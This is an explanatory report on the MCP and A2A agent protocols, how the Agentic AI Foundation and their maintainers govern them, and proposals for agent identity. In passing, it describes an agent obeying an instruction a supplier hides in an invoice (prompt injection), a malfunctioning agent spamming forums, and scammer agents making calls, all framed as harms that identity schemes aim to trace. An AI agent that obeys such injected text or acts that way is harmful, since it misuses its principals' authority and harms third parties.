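# Open agent protocols under industry foundations, and whether standards bodies can add identity features that make agents safer

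## What agent protocols, identity checks and standards bodies are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and then does it through other software, such as by searching a database, sending an email or paying a bill. The agent and the other software need a protocol, an agreed set of rules for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. Both are open, which means that anyone may read the protocol specification, the published text that sets out what messages two programs must exchange, and write software that follows it.

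The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols. MCP joined in December 2025 and A2A in August 2026. The July 2026 release post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month, so a change to the specification can affect a lot of software. One change under discussion is a standard way for an agent to prove its identity, which both protocols currently leave mostly to other standards.

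### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company runs an agent in the cloud that handles supplier invoices. An employee, Alice, asks it to find the unpaid invoices, remove duplicates and schedule payment for the rest. She then goes home while the agent works. It needs access to the company's finance server, and it passes the search for duplicates to a sub-agent that another team built.

The first leg runs over MCP. The project's architecture guide, Model Context Protocol (2026), divides the work between a host (the AI application), a server (the program that offers tools or data) and a client (the component inside the host that looks after the connection to one server). For Alice's invoices the exchange goes like this:

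1. The client asks the finance server for its tools. The server returns a list, and each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a template of the inputs the tool accepts. One of them is, say, `list_unpaid_invoices`.
2. The host shows that list to the language model, together with the tools of any other server it has connected to.
3. The model picks `list_unpaid_invoices` and fills in the inputs. It sends nothing over the network itself: the host intercepts the choice, and the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the inputs.
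4. The server runs the query and returns the invoices. The host adds them to the model's conversation, and the model chooses its next step.

Each of those requests also carries a small block of metadata, which normally includes the client's name and version. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that senders report these names themselves and the protocol does not verify them, so any program can call itself the invoice agent. It advises against relying on the names for security decisions. Since the July 2026 version, a server may not infer who is calling from an earlier message on the same connection, so any proof of identity has to travel with each request.

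The second leg, from the invoice agent to the sub-agent, runs over A2A. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer guide on the foundation's site, explains the protocol through four objects. An agent card is a file at a fixed web address that describes an agent, its skills, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A message carries the request. A task is the unit of work, with its own ID and a state such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". An artifact is whatever the task produces. So the invoice agent fetches the sub-agent's card, sends a message asking for duplicates, receives a task ID and follows the task until a list of duplicates arrives.

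The invoice agent never sees how the sub-agent did its work. A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, with its model, memory and tools all hidden, and Ghumare considers this the whole difference from MCP. In practice, the two protocols are used together. The sub-agent also has to read invoices to find duplicates, so it makes its own MCP calls to the finance server. The server now has two callers working on the same task for an employee who is not present.

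### Authentication, authorization and delegation

Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorization means deciding what that party may do. A request can often pass the first check and fail the second. For example, the finance server might confirm that the invoice agent is calling and still refuse to let it change a supplier's bank details.

In delegation, one party acts with authority that another has granted, and the record shows both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (an industry body that publishes login standards), therefore splits authentication into two problems. The first is establishing that the agent software is what it claims to be. The second is establishing who the user is and capturing their intent to grant particular permissions. If the agent simply logs in as Alice, the record shows only Alice,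 and the agent is impersonating her. South describes this as common practice.

Alice's case is one of the easier ones because a single company employs her, runs both agents and owns the finance server. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), plans a project limited to this kind of setting and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

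### What a token is and what a signature proves

An access token is a short piece of data that a program presents to show that it has been granted access. Programs usually get one through OAuth, a family of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises most internet protocols. A token is like a hotel keycard: the front desk issues it, and anyone holding it can open certain doors until checkout.

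The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how this works for an MCP server on the web. The client first sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and directs the client to an authorization server. The client opens the authorization server's page in a browser, the user approves the access, and the authorization server issues a token that the client attaches to every later request. The token grants stated permissions, such as `files:read`, on one MCP server, which must reject tokens issued for any other server.

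Alice can approve the invoice agent in a browser window before she leaves, but the access token may expire halfway through the evening. The client can request a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking her again, but under the MCP specification it must not assume it will get one. Alice may also not know that the sub-agent exists.

A digital signature proves that whoever holds a particular private key signed an exact text. The signer has two linked keys, one private and one public. Software combines the private key with the message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If even one character of the message has changed, the check fails. A successful check doesn't show that the message is true. It also doesn't show that the message is fresh, because a copy passes just as well as the original. To establish who holds the key, an issuer the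 recipient already trusts has to vouch that it belongs to, for example, the company's invoice agent.

Many access tokens are signed by the authorization server that issued them. The finance server can use this signature to confirm that a token is genuine, but not to identify who is presenting it, so a thief with a stolen token passes the same check. Existing standards close much of this gap by tying the token to a key that the rightful client holds.

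### What a pasted key leaves out

Many agents use neither tokens nor signatures of this kind. Instead, someone creates an API key, a long string that a service accepts from whoever sends it, and pastes it into the agent's settings. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post drawing on public comments about the agency's draft, says this is often the fastest way to get a prototype running, but that the key does not prove identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an outside figure that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. The figure is second-hand and is best read only as a sign that the practice is common.

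Say Alice created a key under her own account and pasted it into the invoice agent, which handed it on to the sub-agent so that both could read invoices. At 9:14 p.m. the finance server receives a request to schedule a payment. The key is valid and it belongs to Alice's account. That is all the server has to go on. Nothing in the request shows:

- whether Alice or a piece of software sent it;
- whether it came from the invoice agent, from the sub-agent (whose job was only to look for duplicates), or from a stranger who found the key in a log file;
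- whether Alice asked for payments at all, or only for a list;
- whether her request still stands, supposing she changed her mind at eight.

The company could cancel the key, but that would cut off Alice's agent, the sub-agent and the stranger, and the log would still attribute the payment to Alice. In a comment to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) relays reports from members of its group that agents use people's logins for consequential work. Private equity firms have AI assistants that log in with partners' credentials to vet possible acquisitions, and insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These reports establish that the practice exists, but they include no figures on how common it is.

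The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows all of this, since authorization is optional. For a server that runs on the same machine as its client, MCP advises developers to take credentials from the environment instead of using the OAuth procedure, and those credentials can easily be a pasted key.

### What an identity can name

Proposals to fix this usually involve an identity resource, which is any machine-readable record, defined by a protocol, that identifies an agent, client or server and that another program can fetch and check. A2A's agent card fits this definition, particularly when the publisher signs it. So does the client metadata document, which is now the preferred way to register clients in MCP. The client gives a web address as its identifier, and the authorization server fetches a description from that address. The self-reported name in MCP's metadata does not fit, because there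 is nothing to check it against.

"The agent's identity" can mean at least four different things: the model, the configured agent, the running program, or the person or firm that a delegated grant leads back to. Otsuka and colleagues separate the first three. Their fourth category is the grant itself, which they concede is not quite a type like the others, since any of the other three can carry one.

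| What the identity names | In Alice's case | Typical record | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The language model that the invoice agent uses | A model card, or a fingerprint computed from the model's files | Until retraining |
| The configured agent | That model plus the instructions and tools that make it an invoice agent | An agent card, or a fingerprint of the instructions | A session or a task |
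| The running program | The one process sending requests this evening | A short-lived workload identity from the cloud platform | At most as long as the process runs |
| The person or firm behind it | Alice and her employer | A staff account; a token records what Alice has granted | Years for the account, often hours for the token |

Confusing the rows leads to bad fixes. Thousands of unrelated agents may run on the same model, so proof of the model gives the finance server almost no information about who is calling. A workload identity is much more specific, and Otsuka and colleagues rate it the most mature of the existing tools, but they say it "authenticates the container and not the content". If a supplier hides an instruction in the text of an invoice and the agent obeys it (prompt injection), the credential is still valid, because the right process is still running on the right machine.

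The same paper also proposes a far more ambitious definition of identity, as the continuing match between what an agent is declared to be and what observers see it do. Cards, tokens and signatures are far from enough to establish that match.

### MUST, SHOULD, MAY, and where a feature can live

Specifications use a few capitalised words with fixed meanings, which the IETF defined in 1997 in a document called RFC 2119. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from in particular cases if they have good reason and understand the consequences. MAY marks something optional.

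The difference between MUST and SHOULD matters a lot for security. When an authorization server replies to a client, it can include a field that names itself. The client can compare that name with the one it expected and catch a reply from the wrong server. Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) text, clients MUST check the field when it is present, but authorization servers only SHOULD send it. If a server omits the field and has never advertised that it sends it, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to raise the SHOULD to a MUST in a later version. Authorization is itself optional in MCP, so even a MUST in that part of the text binds only developers who implement it.

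An identity feature could go into the core text, into an extension or into a separate standard. MCP's core is small. Every implementation MUST support the basic message format, the rules for agreeing on a version and the patterns in which messages flow. An extension is an optional addition that two programs use if both support it. Features can move between the two. "Tasks", a way of handling long-running jobs, entered MCP's core as an experiment in November 2025. The maintainers turned it into an extension after production use showed how much redesign it needed, as the release candidate announcement explains (Model Context Protocol, 2026). OAuth is an example of a separate standard. MCP's authorization text draws on parts of eight IETF documents and two from the OpenID Foundation.

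Where an identity check is specified determines who has to do the work. If the core protocol required one, every developer would have to implement it, even for a weather tool with nothing to protect. An extension would require work only from developers who chose to adopt it. A separate standard could serve MCP, A2A and later protocols, but people outside the protocol projects would write it.

### Foundations and standards bodies

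Those outsiders mostly work through standards bodies, which publish specifications through a formal consensus process. Examples include the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains web standards. Industry foundations such as the Linux Foundation also publish specifications, but they are a different kind of institution.

Standards bodies and foundations differ in who may take part. The IETF has no members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. Participants formally speak for themselves, though many have an employer with an interest in the result. The W3C has member organisations that pay dues, and it also invites some outside experts. Member companies fund a foundation through dues, and larger dues commonly buy a seat on its governing board. Its technical projects tend to be more open, since anyone can propose a change or argue about one in public.

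In a foundation's project, the maintainers decide which proposals to accept, and the board generally keeps to money, trademarks and overall rules. At the IETF, the chairs of a working group judge whether it has reached "rough consensus", which is not a vote count, and a steering group then reviews the document before publication. Someone who loses the argument can appeal. A few maintainers who agree can act quickly, while IETF chairs have to show that they dealt with the objections.

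A company that helps write a standard may later charge others to use it if it holds patents the standard relies on. IETF participants must disclose any patents they know of that cover their contributions and that they or their employers control, but they don't have to license those patents for free. The W3C goes further and asks working group members to commit to royalty-free licences for patents essential to the standard. Foundation projects usually rely on their open-source licence. Apache 2.0, a common choice, includes a patent licence from each contributor for that contributor's own contributions, but it doesn't cover patents held by companies that never contributed.

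The agent protocols have also moved faster than the IETF's work on OAuth 2.1. A2A was first published in April 2025 and reached a frozen version 1.0 in March 2026. MCP's maintainers published their last two releases eight months apart, and the second removed the protocol's whole system of sessions. An IETF working group took on OAuth 2.1, a tidied-up edition of OAuth, in 2020, and MCP's July 2026 text still cited it as a numbered draft. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because OAuth 2.1 mostly consolidates rules that developers could already follow, so nobody had to wait for it. Still, the difference in speed will matter to a company deploying agents this year, and MCP's maintainers chose to build on the unfinished draft.

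## How the Agentic AI Foundation runs MCP and A2A, and who decides

MCP's maintainers had formal rules for such decisions before they had a foundation. The project ran informally for its first eight months at Anthropic. In July 2025 it announced a governance model with three ranks of maintainer and a written procedure for changing the protocol. The procedure, called the Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), borrows from similar documents in Python and Rust. Two of the project's founders, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, became Lead Maintainers, with power to overrule everyone else.

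Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, before MCP joined a foundation. More than 100 technology firms supported A2A by then, according to THE Journal's *Linux Foundation Adopts Protocol for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025). IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) treats the merger as a sign that the field was settling on one standard.

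The AAIF opened on 9 December 2025 with three projects: Anthropic's MCP; goose, an agent program from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents. The launch release from the Linux Foundation (2025) names 49 member companies. By August 2026, membership had passed 250. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reported that A2A moved to the AAIF that month from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio. MCP and A2A now share a host, but each keeps its own technical leadership.

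### What a donation transfers

A donated project moves to a new legal entity. For MCP, this is LF Projects, LLC, a company through which the Linux Foundation holds projects. The Model Context Protocol's governance page refers anyone who wants to use the MCP trademark to that company's policies. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone, under Apache 2.0 for code and specification text and a Creative Commons licence for other documentation. Neither Anthropic nor the Linux Foundation can therefore take back what the project has already published. Google's donation of A2A also included the software development kits and developer tooling.

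On the day of the donation, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project told its users that little would change. It said the same maintainers would keep making decisions and the Linux Foundation "will not dictate the technical direction of MCP". But LF Projects now has to approve any change to MCP's governance rules, in addition to the project's own vote.

### The board and its price list

The foundation's governing board decides how to spend its money, which members to recruit and which new projects to admit. Influence over the board depends on dues. The Agentic AI Foundation charges these prices to companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

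| Tier | Dues | Say on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate candidates for a shared, elected seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | No seat; may nominate people to committees |
| Associate (non-profits, universities, government bodies) | Free | None |

The founding members took all eight Platinum seats: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation now marks the tier as unavailable, so a ninth company can't buy a Platinum seat. Zhong Wu of Shopify joined the board in January 2026 to represent the Gold members, and David Nalley of AWS became its chair in February.

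The Technical Committee consists of one representative from each of the same eight companies. It sets the requirements for projects that want to join and reviews their applications, according to Nalley (2026) in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. It has no role in editing MCP or A2A. Anyone may watch its fortnightly meetings. Applicants need good adoption, clear governance and security practices, a realistic plan for the next 6 to 12 months, and enough support to grow beyond one company, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*.

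The board has also set up seven working groups, including one on identity and trust. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page, that group's remit includes portable identity for agents, delegation protocols and the way permissions pass from one agent to another. These are roughly the things Alice's finance server couldn't establish at 9:14 p.m. Grant Miller of IBM chairs the group, and Alper Dedeoğlu of SAP is co-chair. The group writes proposals for the board and the Technical Committee, neither of which edits protocol specifications.

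### How a change gets into MCP

Suppose an engineer wants MCP servers to be able to demand a signed record of which agent is calling. Her employer doesn't have to belong to the foundation, and membership wouldn't give her a vote. Under the current edition of Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, her proposal would go through these stages:

1. She takes the idea to one of MCP's own working groups and builds a prototype that reviewers can run. A design document without code isn't enough. She should try the idea as an extension first, if it can work as one.
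2. She posts a draft on GitHub, where the project keeps its text. The draft has no official standing until a working group agrees to sponsor it. After 180 days without a sponsor it becomes "dormant" and the project closes it, though she can revive it by finding one. Core Maintainers can sponsor a proposal themselves but generally don't.
3. Once she has a sponsor and the informal review is over, the sponsor puts the proposal in the queue for the Core Maintainers. They hear a presentation and then hold a recorded vote that stays open for seven days.
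4. If they accept it, she writes the exact specification text. Someone, often the author, also writes a conformance test, which is a program that checks whether other software follows the new rules.
5. The sponsor confirms that everything is in place and marks the proposal final.

Many important decisions are made early. *MCP Group Governance and Charter Template* (Soria Parra and Novotny, 2025) lets a working group's lead close a proposal that doesn't fit the roadmap, provided the lead gives written reasons. The proposal's author can appeal to the Core Maintainers. Inside the group, a significant proposal passes if nobody objects within ten days. A member who blocks it has to offer an alternative or state what would resolve the objection. The group then votes, with half its active members needed for a quorum. If the vote doesn't settle the matter, the Core Maintainers choose one of themselves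 to decide, ideally someone who doesn't share an employer with any of the parties.

Under the November 2026 edition of the roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), proposals outside its five priority areas face a longer queue and a higher bar. This helps our engineer, because agent identity is in one of the five and a working group for it is forming under two Core Maintainers. However, the review window for the next release, due on 30 March 2027, closes in mid-January. If she misses that window, she will have to wait for the September release.

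The six Core Maintainers and two Lead Maintainers can vote on her proposal. To pass, it needs votes from more than half of these eight people, so she needs five votes however many take part. Five votes against would reject the proposal in its current form, and any other result would send it back to draft. This is stricter than the procedure in an earlier edition of the Model Context Protocol guidelines, which had the Core Maintainers settle proposals at fortnightly meetings and didn't state how many votes were needed.

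The conformance test is also a recent requirement, which the Model Context Protocol adopted in 2026. Developers implement the English specification in several programming languages, and tests sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant software kits behaved differently. A file must now match every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal to either a check or a documented reason for not testing it. Software fails the test if it breaks a MUST and gets a warning if it ignores a SHOULD.

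This could be quite useful for an identity feature. Someone would have to turn a vague line such as "servers SHOULD verify the agent" into something a test program can observe from outside, or explain on the record why that can't be done. A passing test would only show that the software can do the check, and the company running the server might never switch it on. The rule also covers only standards-track proposals. Extensions have a separate track, where one accepted SEP brings an extension to beta and a second makes it stable.

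### The Lead Maintainers' veto

Either Lead Maintainer can veto any decision in the project, including a proposal that has won the vote. The current edition of Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* also lets Lead Maintainers act alone and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. The project calls the role "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking open-source title. The version of the ladder first adopted described the post as a lifetime appointment for founders, who should step in only on contested governance questions or when the Core Maintainers can't agree.

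When a Lead Maintainer leaves, any remaining Lead Maintainers choose the successor, and the Core Maintainers choose only if none remain. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) rejected an open election as slow and potentially disruptive. Spahr-Summers has since become emeritus, and in April 2026 MCP named Den Delimarsky as the second Lead Maintainer. Delimarsky works for Anthropic, which he joined from Microsoft, and co-wrote MCP's authorization specification, so one of the two people with a veto knows the identity question very well.

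The veto is also hard to remove. Only Lead Maintainers may propose an amendment to the governance rules. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, currently six of the eight, must then approve it after a comment period of at least five days, and LF Projects must also agree. Soria Parra argued for restricting proposals because a stream of amendments could unsettle the project. As a result, the other six maintainers could not bring the veto's removal to a vote even if they all wanted it.

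### A2A's eight company seats

Nobody at A2A has comparable power. A2A's governance text puts a Technical Steering Committee in charge, with one seat each for AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM Research, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Each company appoints one employee, whom it can replace at any time, and each member has one vote. Half the committee makes a quorum, and most decisions at a meeting need only a majority of those present, so three votes can be enough if four members attend. An electronic vote needs five.

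Under A2A's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance*, anyone may propose an extension, including one for identity, and it becomes an official experiment once one maintainer sponsors it. The committee can then vote to make it official if it has a production-quality implementation, documentation, some evidence of interest and people committed to maintaining it. Another vote can move it into the core protocol. Until it joins the core, adoption is voluntary. A2A's software development kits may leave out official extensions, and those that include one must keep it off until a developer turns it on.

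The founders intended the company seats to last only through a start-up phase. The committee is supposed to choose a permanent arrangement, perhaps with elections, to take effect 18 months after the project began, unless it picks another date. Counting from June 2025, that would be December 2026.

### Could the foundation force an identity feature into MCP?

Under the published rules, the foundation's board, Technical Committee and Identity and Trust group have no vote on an MCP Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). The identity group can't sponsor one either, because sponsorship has to come from a working group inside MCP or from the Core Maintainers.

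MCP's governance rules give no authority to the Agentic AI Foundation's chief technology officer, Manik Surtani. The foundation's leadership page lists him as responsible for its technical output, including "standards and protocols", but this is only a job description. The rules do let LF Projects refuse a governance change, though a refusal only leaves the existing rules in place.

The foundation would have to rely on persuasion or competition. Miller and Dedeoğlu could take a design to MCP's new identity working group and argue for it like anyone else. The board could admit a separate identity project and pay for its promotion, and member companies could build it into their products without waiting for MCP. The last resort would be a fork, since the Apache licence lets anyone copy the specification, add a compulsory identity check and publish the result under another name. A fork would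 be legally easy, but it would be hard to get ChatGPT, Claude and thousands of servers to follow it.

The foundation's identity group could get its proposals into A2A more easily than into MCP. Employees of IBM and SAP lead the group, and the two companies hold two of the eight seats on A2A's steering committee. If all eight members were present, IBM and SAP would need three more companies to agree.

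Who controls MCP matters less because its maintainers aren't hostile to identity work. The Model Context Protocol index lists at least six final proposals on authorization, and the roadmap commits the new working group to adapting existing standards for agents. A dispute is more likely over which design to adopt, and the maintainers can reject the one the foundation prefers.

### How neutral is it?

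In its August 2026 announcement about A2A, the foundation argues that the protocol's more than 150 backers, many of them direct competitors, only hold together because governance is neutral and no participant is in control. That fairly describes A2A's committee, at least among the eight companies on it, but it is harder to say the same of MCP.

Four of the eight people who vote on MCP proposals work for Anthropic: Soria Parra, Delimarsky, Paul Carleton and Peter Alexander, whose employer appears in Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*. Of the other four, Clare Liguori works at AWS, Caitie McCaffrey at Microsoft and Nick Cooper at OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026).

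Anthropic's four votes are one short of the number needed to pass a proposal. The four maintainers who hold them could block any proposal by withholding their votes, even if no one used the veto. To change the governance rules, they would need two more votes from outside Anthropic. Under the rules, a Lead Maintainer could change all of these numbers by removing Core Maintainers who disagree, but doing so in public would risk losing the support of rivals, which the protocol depends on.

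These are limits on what the four could do if they voted together, which colleagues don't always do. The rules assign every role to an individual and reserve no seats for companies, and maintainers are supposed to put the protocol's interests above their employer's. The contributor ladder includes a safeguard against "organizational capture": new members are asked to find two sponsors from different organisations. But sponsorship by a single Core Maintainer is also enough, which weakens the safeguard considerably.

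A company that pays $350,000 for a board seat gets a say in budgets, new projects and publicity, but not a vote on SEPs, which weakens the objection to the seat's price. An engineer from a five-person start-up could become a Core Maintainer without the start-up paying anything. In practice, though, at least seven of MCP's eight voters work for companies with Platinum seats. Large firms can lend the project senior engineers for months or years, which most small firms can't do.

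The best evidence for neutrality is that rivals have worked together on MCP. OpenAI had built its own way for tools to show forms and charts inside a chat. Together with Anthropic and a community project, it turned this into MCP Apps, an official extension that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code now support. The proposal is dated 21 November 2025 in the index, 18 days before the foundation opened, so the dates don't support Nalley's claim that the foundation made the collaboration possible. OpenAI was evidently willing to work on MCP while Anthropic still owned the project's home, which is good news for the protocol.

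Another worry is that a company may be able to capture an open protocol without controlling its specification. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, compares the risk to what happened with Android. Android's code is open, but phone makers that wanted Google's app store also had to install Google's other apps, and the European Union fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over such practices. With agents, the pressure could come from hosting. OpenAI and Google now offer to run the whole agent on their own servers, close to their built-in search tools, while calls to another company's MCP server have to go over the network. If the built-in tools are faster, developers may drift towards them without any change to the protocol.

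The post offers no measurements of that speed difference, so this part is a forecast. In remarks to TechCrunch that the post quotes, Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, accepted that one company's version may come to dominate and argued that in open source "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control". Still, the same could easily happen with identity. A company that hosts millions of agents could decide for itself which credentials they carry, and server operators would probably accept them even if MCP specified different ones.

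### What Kubernetes does differently

Kubernetes, another Linux Foundation project, manages software that runs across many machines. Its community elects all seven members of its steering committee for two-year terms (Kubernetes, *Announcing the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results*, 2025). No company may hold more than a third of the seats, which means at most two. Under the same cap, Anthropic would hold two of MCP's eight votes instead of four.

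| | MCP | A2A | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top body | Two Lead and six Core Maintainers | Eight committee members | Seven committee members |
| Who chooses them | The Lead Maintainers appoint or approve them | Eight named companies | The project's community, by election |
| Most seats for one company | No limit; Anthropic has four | One | Two |
| One-person veto | Yes, for either Lead Maintainer | None | None |

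MCP's maintainers based their contributor ladder and working-group rules on those of Kubernetes, but left out the elections and the cap. The comparison is slightly too favorable to Kubernetes. Under the committee's charter, Kubernetes hands technical decisions to special interest groups, so the cap applies to the people who oversee the project and not directly to those who approve technical changes, whereas in MCP the same eight people do both.

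### What happened when PyTorch moved

In *Igniting Innovation* (2025), Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle measured what changed at PyTorch, a software framework for building AI models, when it moved to a foundation. Meta had controlled PyTorch and handed it to the Linux Foundation in September 2022 with little warning. The code was already open, so outsiders gained no new right to use it, but control of its future changed hands. That makes PyTorch a convenient test. Yue and Nagle compared contributions before and after the move, using records of 4,138 contributors between April 2020 and September 2023.

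After Meta handed over PyTorch, participation by outside firms rose by about 25% and stayed higher. Meta's own participation fell sharply, so the net gain in contributors was small. The outside increase came from chip makers. Companies that only used PyTorch, such as app developers and cloud providers, contributed at the same rate as before. The pattern held with TensorFlow, a similar framework that Google controlled, as a comparison group.

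Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to what each firm stood to lose. A chip maker has to invest in making its hardware work with PyTorch, and while Meta controlled the project, a later decision by Meta could have made that investment worthless. A firm that only builds apps with PyTorch has less at stake. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that AMD, Intel and Nvidia all took seats on the PyTorch Foundation's first board and that the project kept its existing technical governance. MCP also moved to a foundation and kept its technical governance, so a similar effect is plausible there even though its maintainers didn't change.

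For MCP, the equivalent of the chip makers would be firms whose products have to fit its specification. Okta, which sells login systems and was among the AAIF's first Gold members, is an obvious candidate. If the parallel holds, the foundation's hosting of MCP should bring more engineers from identity companies into its working groups. This prediction is tentative because PyTorch is a single case, Nagle's laboratory receives funding from the Linux Foundation, and the study counts code contributions, which are a poor guide to who wins an argument over a specification.

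## The case for building identity into the protocol itself

The boldest change those engineers could propose is a MUST in the core specification requiring every agent that uses MCP or A2A to identify itself in a format the specification defines. Supporters could point to Alice's finance server, which couldn't identify the sender of the 9:14 request. If the payment turns out to be wrong, the company can't identify the agent responsible, warn other services about it or find out who was running it. More logging wouldn't help much, because a server can only log what a request contains.

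The argument for making identity compulsory is mostly about incentives. An agent's developer has to add the identity, but most of the benefit goes to the services the agent calls and the people it might harm. A service that requires identities before most agents have them turns away customers. Developers and services can therefore each wait for the other to act first, and an optional feature could stay rare for years even if nearly everyone wanted it to be common. In theory, requiring identity in the core protocol would make everyone adopt it at the same time.

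### What an ID for an AI system would contain

The fullest account of what such an identity is for comes from AI governance research that is older than both protocols. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, which roughly means one chat session or one running agent with its own user and history. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets an inspector look up that plane's maintenance record as well as facts about 747s in general.

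The proposed ID consists of an identifier and attributes. In the simplest version, the identifier is a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The company running the system would start with three attributes: a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the IDs of any agents that created this one or were created by it. The links would help Alice's company the most. If the invoice agent's request started the sub-agent, the sub-agent's ID would point back to the invoice agent, and the finance server could identify which of them was requesting a payment.

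Services, users and other agents would receive the ID while dealing with the agent. Auditors and regulators could get it afterwards from records. They wouldn't all see the same information. If the ID held the user's legal name, for example, it might be appropriate to show that only to government authorities.

An ID is reliable only if it can't easily be altered in transit, forged in a trusted company's name, or copied from one agent to another. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and a digital signature protects against forgery. Copying is harder to stop, because the ID has to be tied to what the agent sends. Anyone relying on the ID also has to trust whoever wrote it, and even an honest author can get things wrong. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating its system card.

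### The harms it is meant to make traceable

In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent collecting recommendations for its user across many websites starts to malfunction, spamming forums and overloading services. Each service can cancel the token it issued, but the agent moves on to the next service. With a shared ID, several services could report the same agent to the company running it, which could then shut it down.

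In another scenario, a scammer's agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies, and each sub-agent makes phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record. Police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. The paper also describes an auditor who checks an agent's history for prompt injection and attaches the result to the agent's ID, so that a stranger can read it before sending the agent anything sensitive.

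The paper concedes that police could often trace the scam calls through IP addresses, so the ID might only save time. It also notes that a scammer could choose a company that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agents at home. Its answer is that the telephone company could refuse to connect agents without an ID. This is probably the best reason to make identity compulsory somewhere, because people with something to hide will leave out an ID whenever doing so has no consequences for them.

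But Chan and colleagues recommended only "limited experimentation", with requirements aimed at things like large financial transactions and contacting humans, and they wanted systems without IDs to keep some access to services. A MUST for every MCP request would go well beyond what they recommended.

In a follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) separate an agent's ID from two things it can carry: a link to a legally responsible person or company, and certificates about how the agent behaves. They explain that OAuth tokens can't do the same job because each token belongs to one service, so it can't connect an agent's activity across services or connect a sub-agent to its parent. They also observe that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps even its first user. This need for recognition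 is a good reason to want one common format, and a shared protocol is an obvious place to put it.

Their paper also warns about certificates. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and the paper cites evidence that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Even an ID that works correctly could do more harm than no ID if the certificate it carries is worthless.

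Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want a much tighter link between an agent and a person. In *Binding Agent ID*, they argue that holding a key proves neither who is operating an agent nor which code it is running. Their prototype checks the owner's biometrics, records the link between owner and agent on a blockchain, and produces a mathematical proof that the agent is running the program its owner registered. This would detect swapped code but, like a workload identity, wouldn't detect an instruction hidden in an invoice. A core protocol that required all this would also be far harder to implement than MCP or A2A is today.

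### How A2A signs an agent card

Of the two protocols, A2A has come closer to putting identity in its core. Eight of the 14 top-level fields in its agent card are required: the agent's name, description, version, capabilities, skills, supported interfaces, and default input and output formats. The optional fields include the provider, the login methods the agent accepts, and `signatures`, so a publisher has to name its agent but doesn't have to prove the name.

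The `signatures` field arrived in version 0.3 in July 2025, and version 1.0 settled exactly how to use it, as Ghumare explains in the second part of the foundation's developer guide. A publisher signs a card like this:

1. It sets aside the `signatures` field, because a signature can't cover itself. It also removes certain fields that only hold default values.
2. It puts the rest into a canonical form, a standard layout with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces. Two programs can write the same card with its fields in a different order, and without this step a signature on one version would fail on the other.
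3. It writes a short header that gives the signing method and the ID of the key. The header can also include a web address where readers can find the public key.
4. It signs the header and the card together with its private key and attaches the result.

A reader repeats the first two steps on the card it has fetched. It then gets the public key, from the address in the header or from its own list of trusted keys, and checks the signature. Both sides have to follow the rules for default values exactly, because if a reader's software keeps an empty field that the publisher's software removed, it will reject a genuine card.

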